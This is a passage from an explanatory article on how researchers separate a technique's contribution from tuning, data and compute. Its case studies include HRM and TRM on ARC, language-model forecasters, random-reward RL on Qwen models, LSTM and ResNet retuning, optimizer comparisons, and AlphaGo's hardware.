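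ARC Prize also removed training data. HRM had trained on the worked examples of 960 tasks: 400 from the public training set, 160 from a related collection, and the 400 it would be tested on, without their test answers. A model trained only on those last 400 still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the original. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns the specific tasks it will be tested on and transfers little from other tasks.

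That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the 400 remaining tasks helped one another. A stricter version would train a separate model on each task. ARC Prize had no time to do this but guessed that the score would be close to the 21% that an earlier system by Liao and Gu reached this way. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's 41% depends on learning from several tasks together.

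These experiments show that the loop matters but not why. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) argue that the loop gives HRM more guesses rather than refining an answer step by step. When they looked at HRM's passes on very hard Sudokus, the error on a single puzzle usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in one. HRM also sometimes failed a Sudoku with one empty cell. Ren and Liu improved the guesses by adding easier puzzles to the training data, and increased their number by varying the inputs and combining several saved copies of the model. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%. This fits the guessing explanation, although more attempts and better training data would also help many systems that don't guess.

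### Removing a part after training

Retraining a model without a technique takes a lot of compute, so researchers often switch off part of a finished model instead, which can give a very different answer. ARC Prize trained one HRM with up to 16 passes and tested it with only one, so it could not refine its answers. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass. The refinement loop contributes mainly by changing what the network learns in training. An analyst who only switched it off at test time would see a fairly small loss and badly underestimate its value.

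The same problem affects the analysis of HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025. TRM replaces HRM's two modules with one small network of 7 million parameters, and it did better than HRM on several benchmarks. This is further evidence against the importance of the hierarchy, though TRM changed other things too.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public copy of TRM that scores 40% on the benchmark's 400 public evaluation tasks. TRM normally attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and a vote selects the most common answer. With one unaltered copy and no vote, the score fell to 29.25%. This effect is easy to interpret because voting happens only after training.

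The result for TRM's repeated passes is more ambiguous. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first pass and reached only 40.50% after the last, so the later passes seem to add almost nothing. But HRM's loop helped mostly during training, and Roye-Azar and colleagues accept that the same may be true of TRM's. To find out, someone would have to train TRM with a single pass.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also tested the label that TRM receives with each puzzle. When they replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. HRM, from which TRM descends, sees only the new grid and the label when it takes the test, not the worked examples, so it can tell which rule to apply only from the label. Such a model would fail without the correct label whatever else contributed to its accuracy, so the drop does not show that the labels are responsible for all 40 points.

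A model trained without labels could learn to use the examples directly. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that this worked well when they tried it on larger collections of puzzles, but that labels did significantly better on ARC-AGI-1, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. If the developers are right, the labels help, but a model retrained without them would still score well above zero.

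### Language models that forecast numbers

HRM borrowed only an idea, but several groups working on time-series forecasting borrowed trained models. Time-series forecasting predicts quantities such as electricity use or road traffic from their past values. These groups built forecasters around language models already trained on text, hoping that skill with sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers.

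Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three of these forecasters on 13 datasets. They reproduced the original systems with the original code and settings, then made three altered versions of each. The first removed the language model, the second replaced it with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single transformer block. They left the rest of each forecaster unchanged and trained each altered version as a whole.

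Two measures of error on 13 datasets make 26 comparisons. Tan and colleagues count how often the best of their three altered versions beat the original, and the answers are 26, 22 and 19. This count flatters the altered versions, because they have three chances to win and the original has one. If all four were equally good and luck decided, one of the three would come first about 19.5 times out of 26. The errors that Tan and colleagues publish also allow a fairer count, which compares the original only with the version that has no language model:

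| Forecaster | Language model | Best of three altered versions wins | Version without a language model: wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | 26 of 26 | 16, 9, 1 |
| CALF | GPT-2 | 22 of 26 | 18, 7, 1 |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | 19 of 26 | 13, 11, 2 |

So the language model made no clear difference in OneFitsAll, and the other two forecasters did slightly better without it. Tan and colleagues' conclusion still holds under the fairer count, though it looks less dramatic. The difference in compute strengthens the conclusion, because the language model did not help even with far more parameters and training time. Time-LLM has about 6.6 billion parameters and took 50 hours to train on the weather data, while its altered versions averaged about 245,000 parameters and two minutes.

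Removing a language model takes away both its structure and what it learned from text. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's language model but replaced its learned values with random ones, then trained it on the time series. This didn't change the model's size, shape or the computation it needed. Of four variants, the randomized one had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, while the original, which kept what it had learned from text, had the lowest in 3.

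The other two variants kept the language model frozen, so it could not adapt to the series. In these variants, the model pretrained on text beat the one with random weights in 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by much more than 3%. Pretraining on text apparently helped forecasting slightly, but training on the series made up for its absence.

Forecasting may still have something to learn from language processing. Tan and colleagues built a forecaster from the simplest successful parts. It cuts a series into short segments and passes them through one attention layer, and attention became popular through its use in language models. Importing a whole trained language model, however, failed. Tan and colleagues tested only regularly spaced series, and they expect language models to be more useful where forecasting involves text.

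Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, calls the evidence on language models in time-series forecasting "mixed". It also points out that an experimenter who removes the language model but also changes the data preparation or the tuning budget is testing a different system. Tan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they kept the rest of each forecaster unchanged.

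### A reward that should do nothing

Dummies are rarer in AI research than plain replacements, but one experiment with them changed how people interpret a line of work on reasoning models. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward, had succeeded in games such as Go before laboratories used it to make language models better at mathematics. In the usual version, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A natural explanation for a rise in scores is that the model learned from being told which answers were right.

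Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct ones | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
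| Incorrect | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Each answer with a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any that present a result in the expected notation | 13.8 points |

The random reward is the true dummy because it contains no information about mathematics. It still produced nearly three quarters as much gain as correct rewards did. As a check, Shao and colleagues also set the chance of a reward to zero, and the model did not change.

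Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative, also improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 training steps, and by only 4.9 points on a second set of competition problems. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which was less reliable. Random rewards did little or nothing for Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and some of their scores fell. The two OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

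Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

To test whether the code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made untrained models begin every answer with a sentence promising to use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell by 21.6. The same habit helped one model and hurt the other, which explains why a training method that merely strengthens habits would help only some models.

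It remains to explain how a random reward can strengthen anything. The training method, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If rewards are random, each answer's advantage is zero on average, so these changes should cancel out. But GRPO also has a limit called clipping. Once an update has raised a word's probability more than 20% above its previous value, a positive advantage no longer raises it further, though a negative one can still lower it.

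A word with a probability of 2% can easily reach its clipping limit of 2.4%, but a word with a probability of 85% never can, because its limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore tends to favor words that were already likely over the rest, and with them the model's existing behavior.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation with an ablation. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. But results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs still reached high scores by chance. A single run could have supported either conclusion, and each took about a day on eight GPUs, so researchers are tempted to stop at one. Shao and colleagues also disabled clipping indirectly, by changing how many answers the model processed between updates. Those runs were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the amount of training changed along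 with the clipping.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a broadly similar account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. Others suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards. Given the opening words of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the right answer, while Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

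Shao and colleagues found something similar on the 2025 edition of a hard school competition, held after all the models were released. Random rewards had added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but the gains from dummy rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random rewards activate memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to show. Habit and memory could both contribute, since clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, including reciting memorised answers.

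The size of these gains also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers of this kind, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the untrained model's score varies a lot with the prompt, and even meaningless placeholder text could raise it significantly.

The sentence about Python, for example, brought the untrained model to 64.4%. From that baseline, correct rewards added 14.1 points and random rewards added 6.4, so random rewards account for less than half of the gain instead of nearly three quarters. With either baseline, a laboratory that had tested only correct rewards on Qwen2.5-Math would have overestimated the reward signal's contribution.

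We can't subtract the gain from dummy rewards and call the rest the effect of correct rewards, because the two kinds of training reached their scores in partly different ways. With random rewards, the model wrote more and more code, whereas with correct rewards it first wrote more code and then less, as it became better at reasoning in ordinary language. The comparison shows that a large gain is possible without any useful reward, but not that the same process produced an equally large part of the gain from correct rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends dummy rewards as a routine control, along with tests on several families of models.

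### What ablation cannot show

If two parts can do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both look useless. In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers that contained no Python. With the format reward, the improvement disappeared, as expected if writing code had caused it. With the incorrect reward, the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before. Shao and colleagues suspect that another useful habit, such as repeating itself less, produced the improvement instead. Anyone who had tested only the incorrect reward would have concluded that code was irrelevant.

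The remedy is to remove parts in combination as well as one at a time, but the number of systems grows quickly. Two parts require four systems and ten require 1,024, and each system needs several training runs. AlphaFold 2's developers published ablations, but nobody tries every combination for a design with that many new parts.

Ablation can also mislead because developers tune the rest of a system to suit the part being tested. HRM's modules each take two steps per cycle, and ARC Prize found that taking more or fewer made the model worse. Two steps may be especially good, or the developers may simply have chosen the other settings to suit two steps. If an experimenter removes a part without adjusting the other settings, the drop in performance includes the effect of the mismatch. Retuning the altered system fixes this, but then more than one thing has changed, and the result depends on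 how much effort the experimenter put into retuning.

Researchers also run ablations on small models or short training runs to save money, and the results may not hold for the full system. Roye-Azar and colleagues trained TRM twice, once on the original puzzles alone and once with 1,000 altered copies of each example. They stopped both runs after 2,500 of a planned 778,000 steps. By then the model trained without altered copies solved 0.38% of the test puzzles and the other solved none, so the copies looked useless or even harmful. Yet in ARC Prize's experiments with HRM, altered copies improved the score significantly.

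Roye-Azar and colleagues treat their result as describing only early training, and they already had a hint that it would not last. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 1,000 attempts was right, the model with altered copies solved 1.63% of puzzles and the other model solved 0.38%. Some techniques bring gains that grow with compute, and an ablation run with little compute will underrate them.

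## Giving the older method the same tuning and resources

An ablation usually runs the older method with settings that developers chose for the new one. The reverse test starts from the old system. The experimenter keeps the old method, gives it the new system's training recipe, data and compute, tunes it as thoroughly, and measures how much of the gap closes. In the invented example, both tests supply the table's score for the old method on new compute. But in the reverse test the old method has its own settings, so it might score 65 instead of 55. The technique would then add 20 points to the finished system, not 30.

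Tuning means choosing the settings that a network doesn't learn. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's parameters. Another is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Researchers can't calculate the best values in advance, so they train the network many times with different values and keep the ones that work best on examples held back from training.

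People who invent a method tune it a lot during development, but often copy the older method's score from an old paper, so they compare a tuned system with a neglected one. Even careful experimenters sometimes leave a baseline untuned, as ARC Prize did with the transformer it put into the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### Recurrent language models in 2017

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran the reverse test on programs that predict the next word of a text. Most such programs were then recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The standard design, the LSTM, dated from 1997. Two newer designs had apparently beaten it: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. Neither was imported from another field, but unequal tuning distorts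 the comparison in the same way.

Melis and colleagues gave every design the same number of parameters and tuned them with a Google program that tries combinations of settings and uses the results to pick the next ones. Even with only six or seven settings to choose, the tuning took thousands of training runs to settle. The table shows the perplexity of networks with about 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

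| Design | Published result | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues say differences above 1.0 are reliable in these experiments, so its lead over the RHN is secure. Its lead over NAS is less certain, because they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only a one-layer NAS, and the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, practically the same as NAS. But on a second collection of text, the LSTM beat NAS by 3.9 and the RHN by 9.7. On a third, the LSTM and the RHN tied.

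The LSTM gained much more than the RHN. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their set-up happened to suit LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the RHN's developers had already tuned it harder, which they call "nearly unavoidable" during model development.

The ranking is now only of historical interest, because transformers have replaced recurrent networks as the dominant design in language processing, as Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) note in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. The warning about baselines still applies, since even a well-tuned baseline is only the best version found so far. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) improved further on the 2019 results of an LSTM variant, in one case using two layers and 200 passes through the data where the earlier version had used four layers and 29 passes.

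### ResNet-50 with a modern recipe

The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, is a much clearer example of an imported technique. It cuts a picture into patches, treats them like the words of a sentence, and otherwise changes little about the transformer that language researchers were using.

Later that year, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) presented DeiT-S, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. Its first guess was right for 79.8% of the test images. The same paper lists 76.2% for ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network of about the same size. The ResNet's score came from an old training recipe, so the whole 3.6-point gap can't safely be credited to the transformer.

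In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how they trained the ResNet-50 network. Their recipe blends pairs of training images into one, randomly skips some layers during training, and uses a different optimizer (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters). After 600 passes through the data, ResNet-50 reached 80.4% accuracy.

Longer training explains only part of the improvement. A lower-compute version of the recipe, with 100 passes through the training data and smaller training images, reached 78.1% accuracy, about two points better than the standard ResNet-50 after 90 passes.

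The 80.4% can't be compared fairly with DeiT-S's score, because DeiT-S had trained for 300 passes. So Wightman and colleagues gave each network 300 passes and the same batch size (the number of images per update), and put serious effort into tuning a separate recipe for each. ResNet-50 then scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 80.4%. The last column below shows results on ImageNet-V2, a second set of test images useful for checking whether a network was tuned to the quirks of the first.

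| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap first reported | 79.8 − 76.2 = 3.6 | 68.5 − 63.3 = 5.2 |
| Gap with each network on its own best recipe | 80.4 − 79.9 = 0.5 | 69.2 − 67.9 = 1.3 |
| Part closed by retuning | 3.1 (86%) | 3.9 (75%) |
| Part the transformer can still claim | 0.5 (14%) | 1.3 (25%) |

Retuning added 3.7 points to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet and 0.6 to DeiT-S's, which narrowed the gap between them by 3.1 points. Both networks needed retuning, because anyone who retuned only the ResNet would have compared its 79.9 with DeiT-S's old 79.8 and concluded that the transformer gave no benefit.

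Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 points on ImageNet and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2. If DeiT-S varies about as much, chance is unlikely to explain either of its remaining leads. The ResNet's 79.9 was itself slightly lucky, since the average was 79.7. But DeiT-S does about 12% more arithmetic per image, so some of its remaining lead may be due to compute.

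If both networks train on one shared recipe, the winner depends on which network the recipe was tuned for. The ResNet wins by 0.3 points on the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but the transformer wins by 1.2 on the one tuned for DeiT-S. An experimenter could therefore get either result while truthfully reporting that both networks had identical settings.

The main finding has held up. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8%, averaged over three seeds, by using a training recipe close to those of vision transformers, so the 76% baseline is out of date. They then altered the network step by step until it resembled a transformer without attention, and reached 81.4%, just ahead of Swin-T, a transformer that needs a similar amount of computation. Those later steps go beyond retuning because they changed the architecture and borrowed several ideas from transformers.

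### Convolutional networks at large scale

ResNet-50 is small, and many researchers believed that convolutional networks would fall behind vision transformers when both were trained on billions of images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) point out that there was surprisingly little evidence for this. Papers on vision transformers often used the original ResNet as their baseline, and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute than anyone had used to train a convolutional network.

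The researchers trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about four billion labelled images, using 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They tuned only simple settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, then trained each network briefly on ImageNet. They took the transformers' accuracy from published papers and estimated how long the same training would take on TPU-v4 chips.

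| Network | Type | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% to 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

At similar compute, there is no performance gap left to attribute to the transformer. The best NFNet trained without extra data had scored 86.8%, so more data and compute added 3.6 points, far more than the difference between any two designs in the table.

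The match is only approximate. The transformers had trained on an earlier version of the dataset with about three billion images. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that NFNets run less efficiently on chips other than the TPU-v4, so the same compute on different hardware would have favoured the transformers a little. NFNets aren't really an old method, since they appeared at about the same time as the first vision transformers. The experiment therefore compares convolution with attention, and it provides little evidence of what a network from 2015 could have done.

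Three years later, this remains a narrow result about labelling photographs. Smith and colleagues accept that transformers may be more practical when one system has to handle several kinds of data, because it can use similar parts for all of them. That is a good reason to adopt a technique, but comparing it with a retuned baseline on ImageNet would not reveal this advantage.

### Optimizers that promised to halve the cost

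Retuning has also changed the results of optimizer comparisons. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and a series of papers claimed that their alternatives trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW.

Several of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. Tuning this one neglected setting gave as large a speedup as the papers claimed for most of the new optimizers.

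They then tuned each of the eleven optimizers by varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and repeating until no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values shift with scale, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings.

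To express an improvement as a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size:

loss = α × D^(−B) + β

Here D is the amount of training data, and α, B and β are constants fitted to the measurements. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with D(new) data, the curve gives the amount D(AdamW) that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speed-up is D(AdamW) ÷ D(new).

No optimizer achieved a speedup of more than 1.4 times over AdamW. For the best group, which includes Muon, the speedup fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with Muon and AdamW had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks, 66.98 and 67.15 respectively.

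Later work casts more doubt on that decline than on the weak baselines. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that in larger models it was the new optimizers that were badly tuned. When they scaled the settings by rules they had derived, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. Their criticism is plausible, because Wen and colleagues describe a full check of their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW.

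Small tuning errors matter a great deal because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues cite an exponent as low as 0.05, at which a 2% error in loss becomes an error of about 40% (0.02 ÷ 0.05) in estimated compute.

The question is still open. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports a speed-up of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20 to 30% for a modified version. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the experimenters chose the settings for both runs by hand, so unequal tuning may have contributed to that result.

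The share of a gain that survives retuning may depend on scale. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon that reduces weight decay as training goes on. With shared settings, the variant seemed to save a third of the compute, a speed-up of 1.52 times. Tuning both versions cut the speed-up to 1.03 times. As the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters (those used for any one word), the share of the gain that survived tuning rose from 10% to 21%. The models are tiny, and the two larger sizes rest on one seed each, so the trend could easily be wrong. If it is right, a test on small models would understate the technique's benefit at larger scales.

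"The same resources" can also mean several things, so an analyst who reports a matched comparison has to say what was matched. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models. With equal data, Muon won all 20 paired comparisons. With equal running time, it won on images but lost on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. When the experimenters could try only one randomly chosen group of settings, Muon fell further short of its best result than AdamW did of its own.

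### If the new method produced the recipe

The main objection to the reverse test is that ResNet-50 reached 80% with a training recipe from 2021, which nobody had when the vision transformer arrived. The transformer may even be the reason the recipe exists. Liu and colleagues say that vision transformers brought new training techniques, including AdamW, into the field. If so, the reverse test
counts improvements in training that came from the transformer as evidence against it.

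There is decent evidence that researchers had to find a better training recipe for transformers but could carry on as before with ResNets. In *Training data-efficient image transformers*, replacing AdamW with the older optimizer used for convolutional networks cut the accuracy of a larger DeiT from 81.8% to 74.5%. Wightman and colleagues found that the two optimizers did about equally well on ResNet-50 at moderate batch sizes.

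This point limits what a retuned baseline can show. The baseline measures what a technique adds today, when anybody can use the recipe with either network. For someone choosing between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S now, half a point is the right figure. To answer the historical question, we need to consider something like Lewis's closest world, where the transformer never reaches vision and the discoveries it led to come later or not at all. ResNet-50 might have stayed near 76% for some time in that world.

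That doesn't mean the original 3.6-point gap was accurate for its time. An analyst can limit the baseline to what existed in 2020. Wightman and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scores 78.4% with DeiT's own recipe, which would leave a gap of 1.4 points. That recipe came from work on transformers, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network older than the vision transformer, is a better comparison. In the same 2020 table as DeiT-S, it scores slightly higher, at 80.1%, with fewer than half the parameters and a higher speed. Its designers had used ImageNet's validation images to search for a good architecture, which may inflate its score, but it was also slightly ahead on ImageNet-V2. So the field could already match DeiT-S without transformers or their training recipe, and ResNet-50 was a poor baseline even at the time.

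The objection is much weaker in the other cases. The LSTM with the published score of 69.0 already used the main methods against overfitting that Melis and colleagues used, and they mostly added a more thorough search. Another group, working in parallel, got an LSTM down to 57.3 in the same year. People could also have tuned AdamW's learning rate at any time, without a new optimizer to show them how. In both cases, the retuned baseline was already achievable when the new technique's advantage was first reported, so the reported advantage was too large even then.

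## Separating the technique from computing power

Computing power is often the most serious rival explanation for a jump in performance, and its effect is hard to separate from that of a technique that only works well on hardware older programs can't use. AlphaGo is a useful case because DeepMind published ratings for many versions of it running on different machines.

Earlier Go programs looked ahead with a tree search, which explored possible sequences of moves. They judged a position using rollouts, which were simulated games played from that position to the end with quick, partly random moves. AlphaGo kept both methods and added convolutional networks that treated the board as a 19 by 19 image. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others, and a value network estimated who was winning.

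### Brundage's case for the hardware

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. On 8 March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardware deserved more credit for the Fan Hui win than it was getting. DeepMind had tested versions of AlphaGo on hardware ranging from 48 CPUs and one GPU to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The method stayed the same, but the rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional level.

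These are Elo ratings, in which only the gap between two players matters. A player 230 points ahead should win 79% of the games, and that gap corresponds to about one amateur rank.

Brundage thought the smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs, and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen. He couldn't find an earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably somewhat better than its predecessors on equal hardware, but that much of its lead came from running on a huge cluster while they ran on small machines. He also wanted to adjust for the data and for the team of 15 to 20 people.

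Rival programs were already improving with neural networks. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the seventh amateur rank on a Go server in January 2016, reportedly because of a neural network. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to reach the fifth.

This last point makes DeepMind look less important, but it supports the technique. The evidence isn't clean, because Facebook's largest version used 64 GPUs.

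"Slightly better" also understates how strong the smallest AlphaGo was. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament in which Crazy Stone was rated 1929 and Zen 1888. The smallest AlphaGo's rating of 2200 is about 270 points above Crazy Stone's, enough to win about 83% of games between them. AlphaGo also had only two seconds per move in the hardware tests, while programs in the tournament had five.

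Brundage extended the trend in AlphaGo's rating as DeepMind added GPUs, and estimated that more hardware and thinking time alone might bring it to about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo won the match, but DeepMind was also improving its methods, so we can't tell from the result whether his estimate was right.

### Why equal hardware is not neutral

The bigger problem with the comparison is that the two kinds of program need different machines, so no machine is neutral between them. AlphaGo's policy network takes 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple rule AlphaGo uses in rollouts takes 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times less. A program that relies on such networks needs GPUs to examine enough positions in the time allowed. If there is only one GPU, AlphaGo's two networks have to share it. Crazy Stone doesn't use GPUs, so removing them doesn't weaken it.

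Even the best choice of network depended on the hardware. DeepMind tried a larger policy network that processed each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. Without search, it won 69% of its games against the standard network. But each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds instead of 4.8, and when both networks were used in AlphaGo's search, the larger one won only 5% of games. On a much faster machine, the larger network might have been the better choice.

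DeepMind also tested versions of the program with components removed, on a single machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs, at five seconds per move. In the versions that searched without a policy network, a simpler rule based on local patterns supplied the candidate moves.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
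| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 |

Removing both networks lowers AlphaGo's rating by 1,433 points, but that drop overstates what they added to computer Go. The remaining program is far weaker than Crazy Stone, partly because Silver and colleagues put less Go knowledge into the rollouts than the leading programs had. AlphaGo's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone is a better measure of the advance. Removing the networks also leaves the GPUs idle, so the ablation removes much of the computing power along with the technique.

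According to the published ratings, AlphaGo without search was weaker than the best existing programs. Brundage wrote that it beat them all, which would have been strong evidence for the networks. The policy network alone was rated 1517, above the open-source programs Pachi (1298) and Fuego (1148) but well below the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen. A stronger policy network, which had also learned by playing against itself, won more than 80% of its games against the first one. That suggests a rating of perhaps 1760, still below both commercial programs. A version of AlphaGo without rollouts did beat every other program, but it still used tree search (its rating was 2177).

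Even so, the stronger policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, while Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move. An earlier convolutional network, trained only to imitate human moves, had won 11% against Pachi. So at Pachi's level of play, a good enough network could replace a lot of run-time compute.

Some of that compute had moved into training, which Brundage's comparison leaves out. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks in total. Even a version of AlphaGo that plays on one GPU benefits from all of that training, so running two programs on equal hardware during play doesn't equalize their total compute.

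The published ratings cover Crazy Stone on one machine and AlphaGo on both one machine and a cluster, but not Crazy Stone on a cluster. On one machine, Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs, while AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. AlphaGo's cluster had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

| | One machine | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | Unknown |
| AlphaGo | 2890 | 3140 |

AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone on one machine, and the cluster added another 250. To account for more than half of the 1,211-point difference, the cluster would have to improve Crazy Stone by more than 605 points. That seems unlikely given AlphaGo's smaller gain, though a weaker program may have more room to improve. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, which would provide the missing cluster rating.

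But the huge cluster is only part of the hardware question, because even eight GPUs provide much more computing power than none. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was about 270 points with one GPU and 961 with eight, although its thinking time also rose from two to five seconds. The networks appear to have added much more strength on a machine that could run them quickly. Because the two interact, there is no natural way to divide the 961 points between the networks and the GPUs.

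### What KataGo added

Brundage had also asked how much AlphaGo depended on its records of human games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength after training only on games against itself, which showed that human data was not essential. But learning without it took a lot of compute. Wu (2019) estimates in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that the main Go run of AlphaZero, the next program in the series, would have taken about 41 years on a single TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

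Facebook's reproduction of this approach, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF with roughly one-fiftieth of the compute, training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF. Each match equalized the programs' thinking time in a different way, so KataGo's advantage doesn't depend on a single method.

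KataGo started from random play, like AlphaZero, and its final network was the same size. To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo without some of its improvements and measured how much longer each took to reach the same rating:

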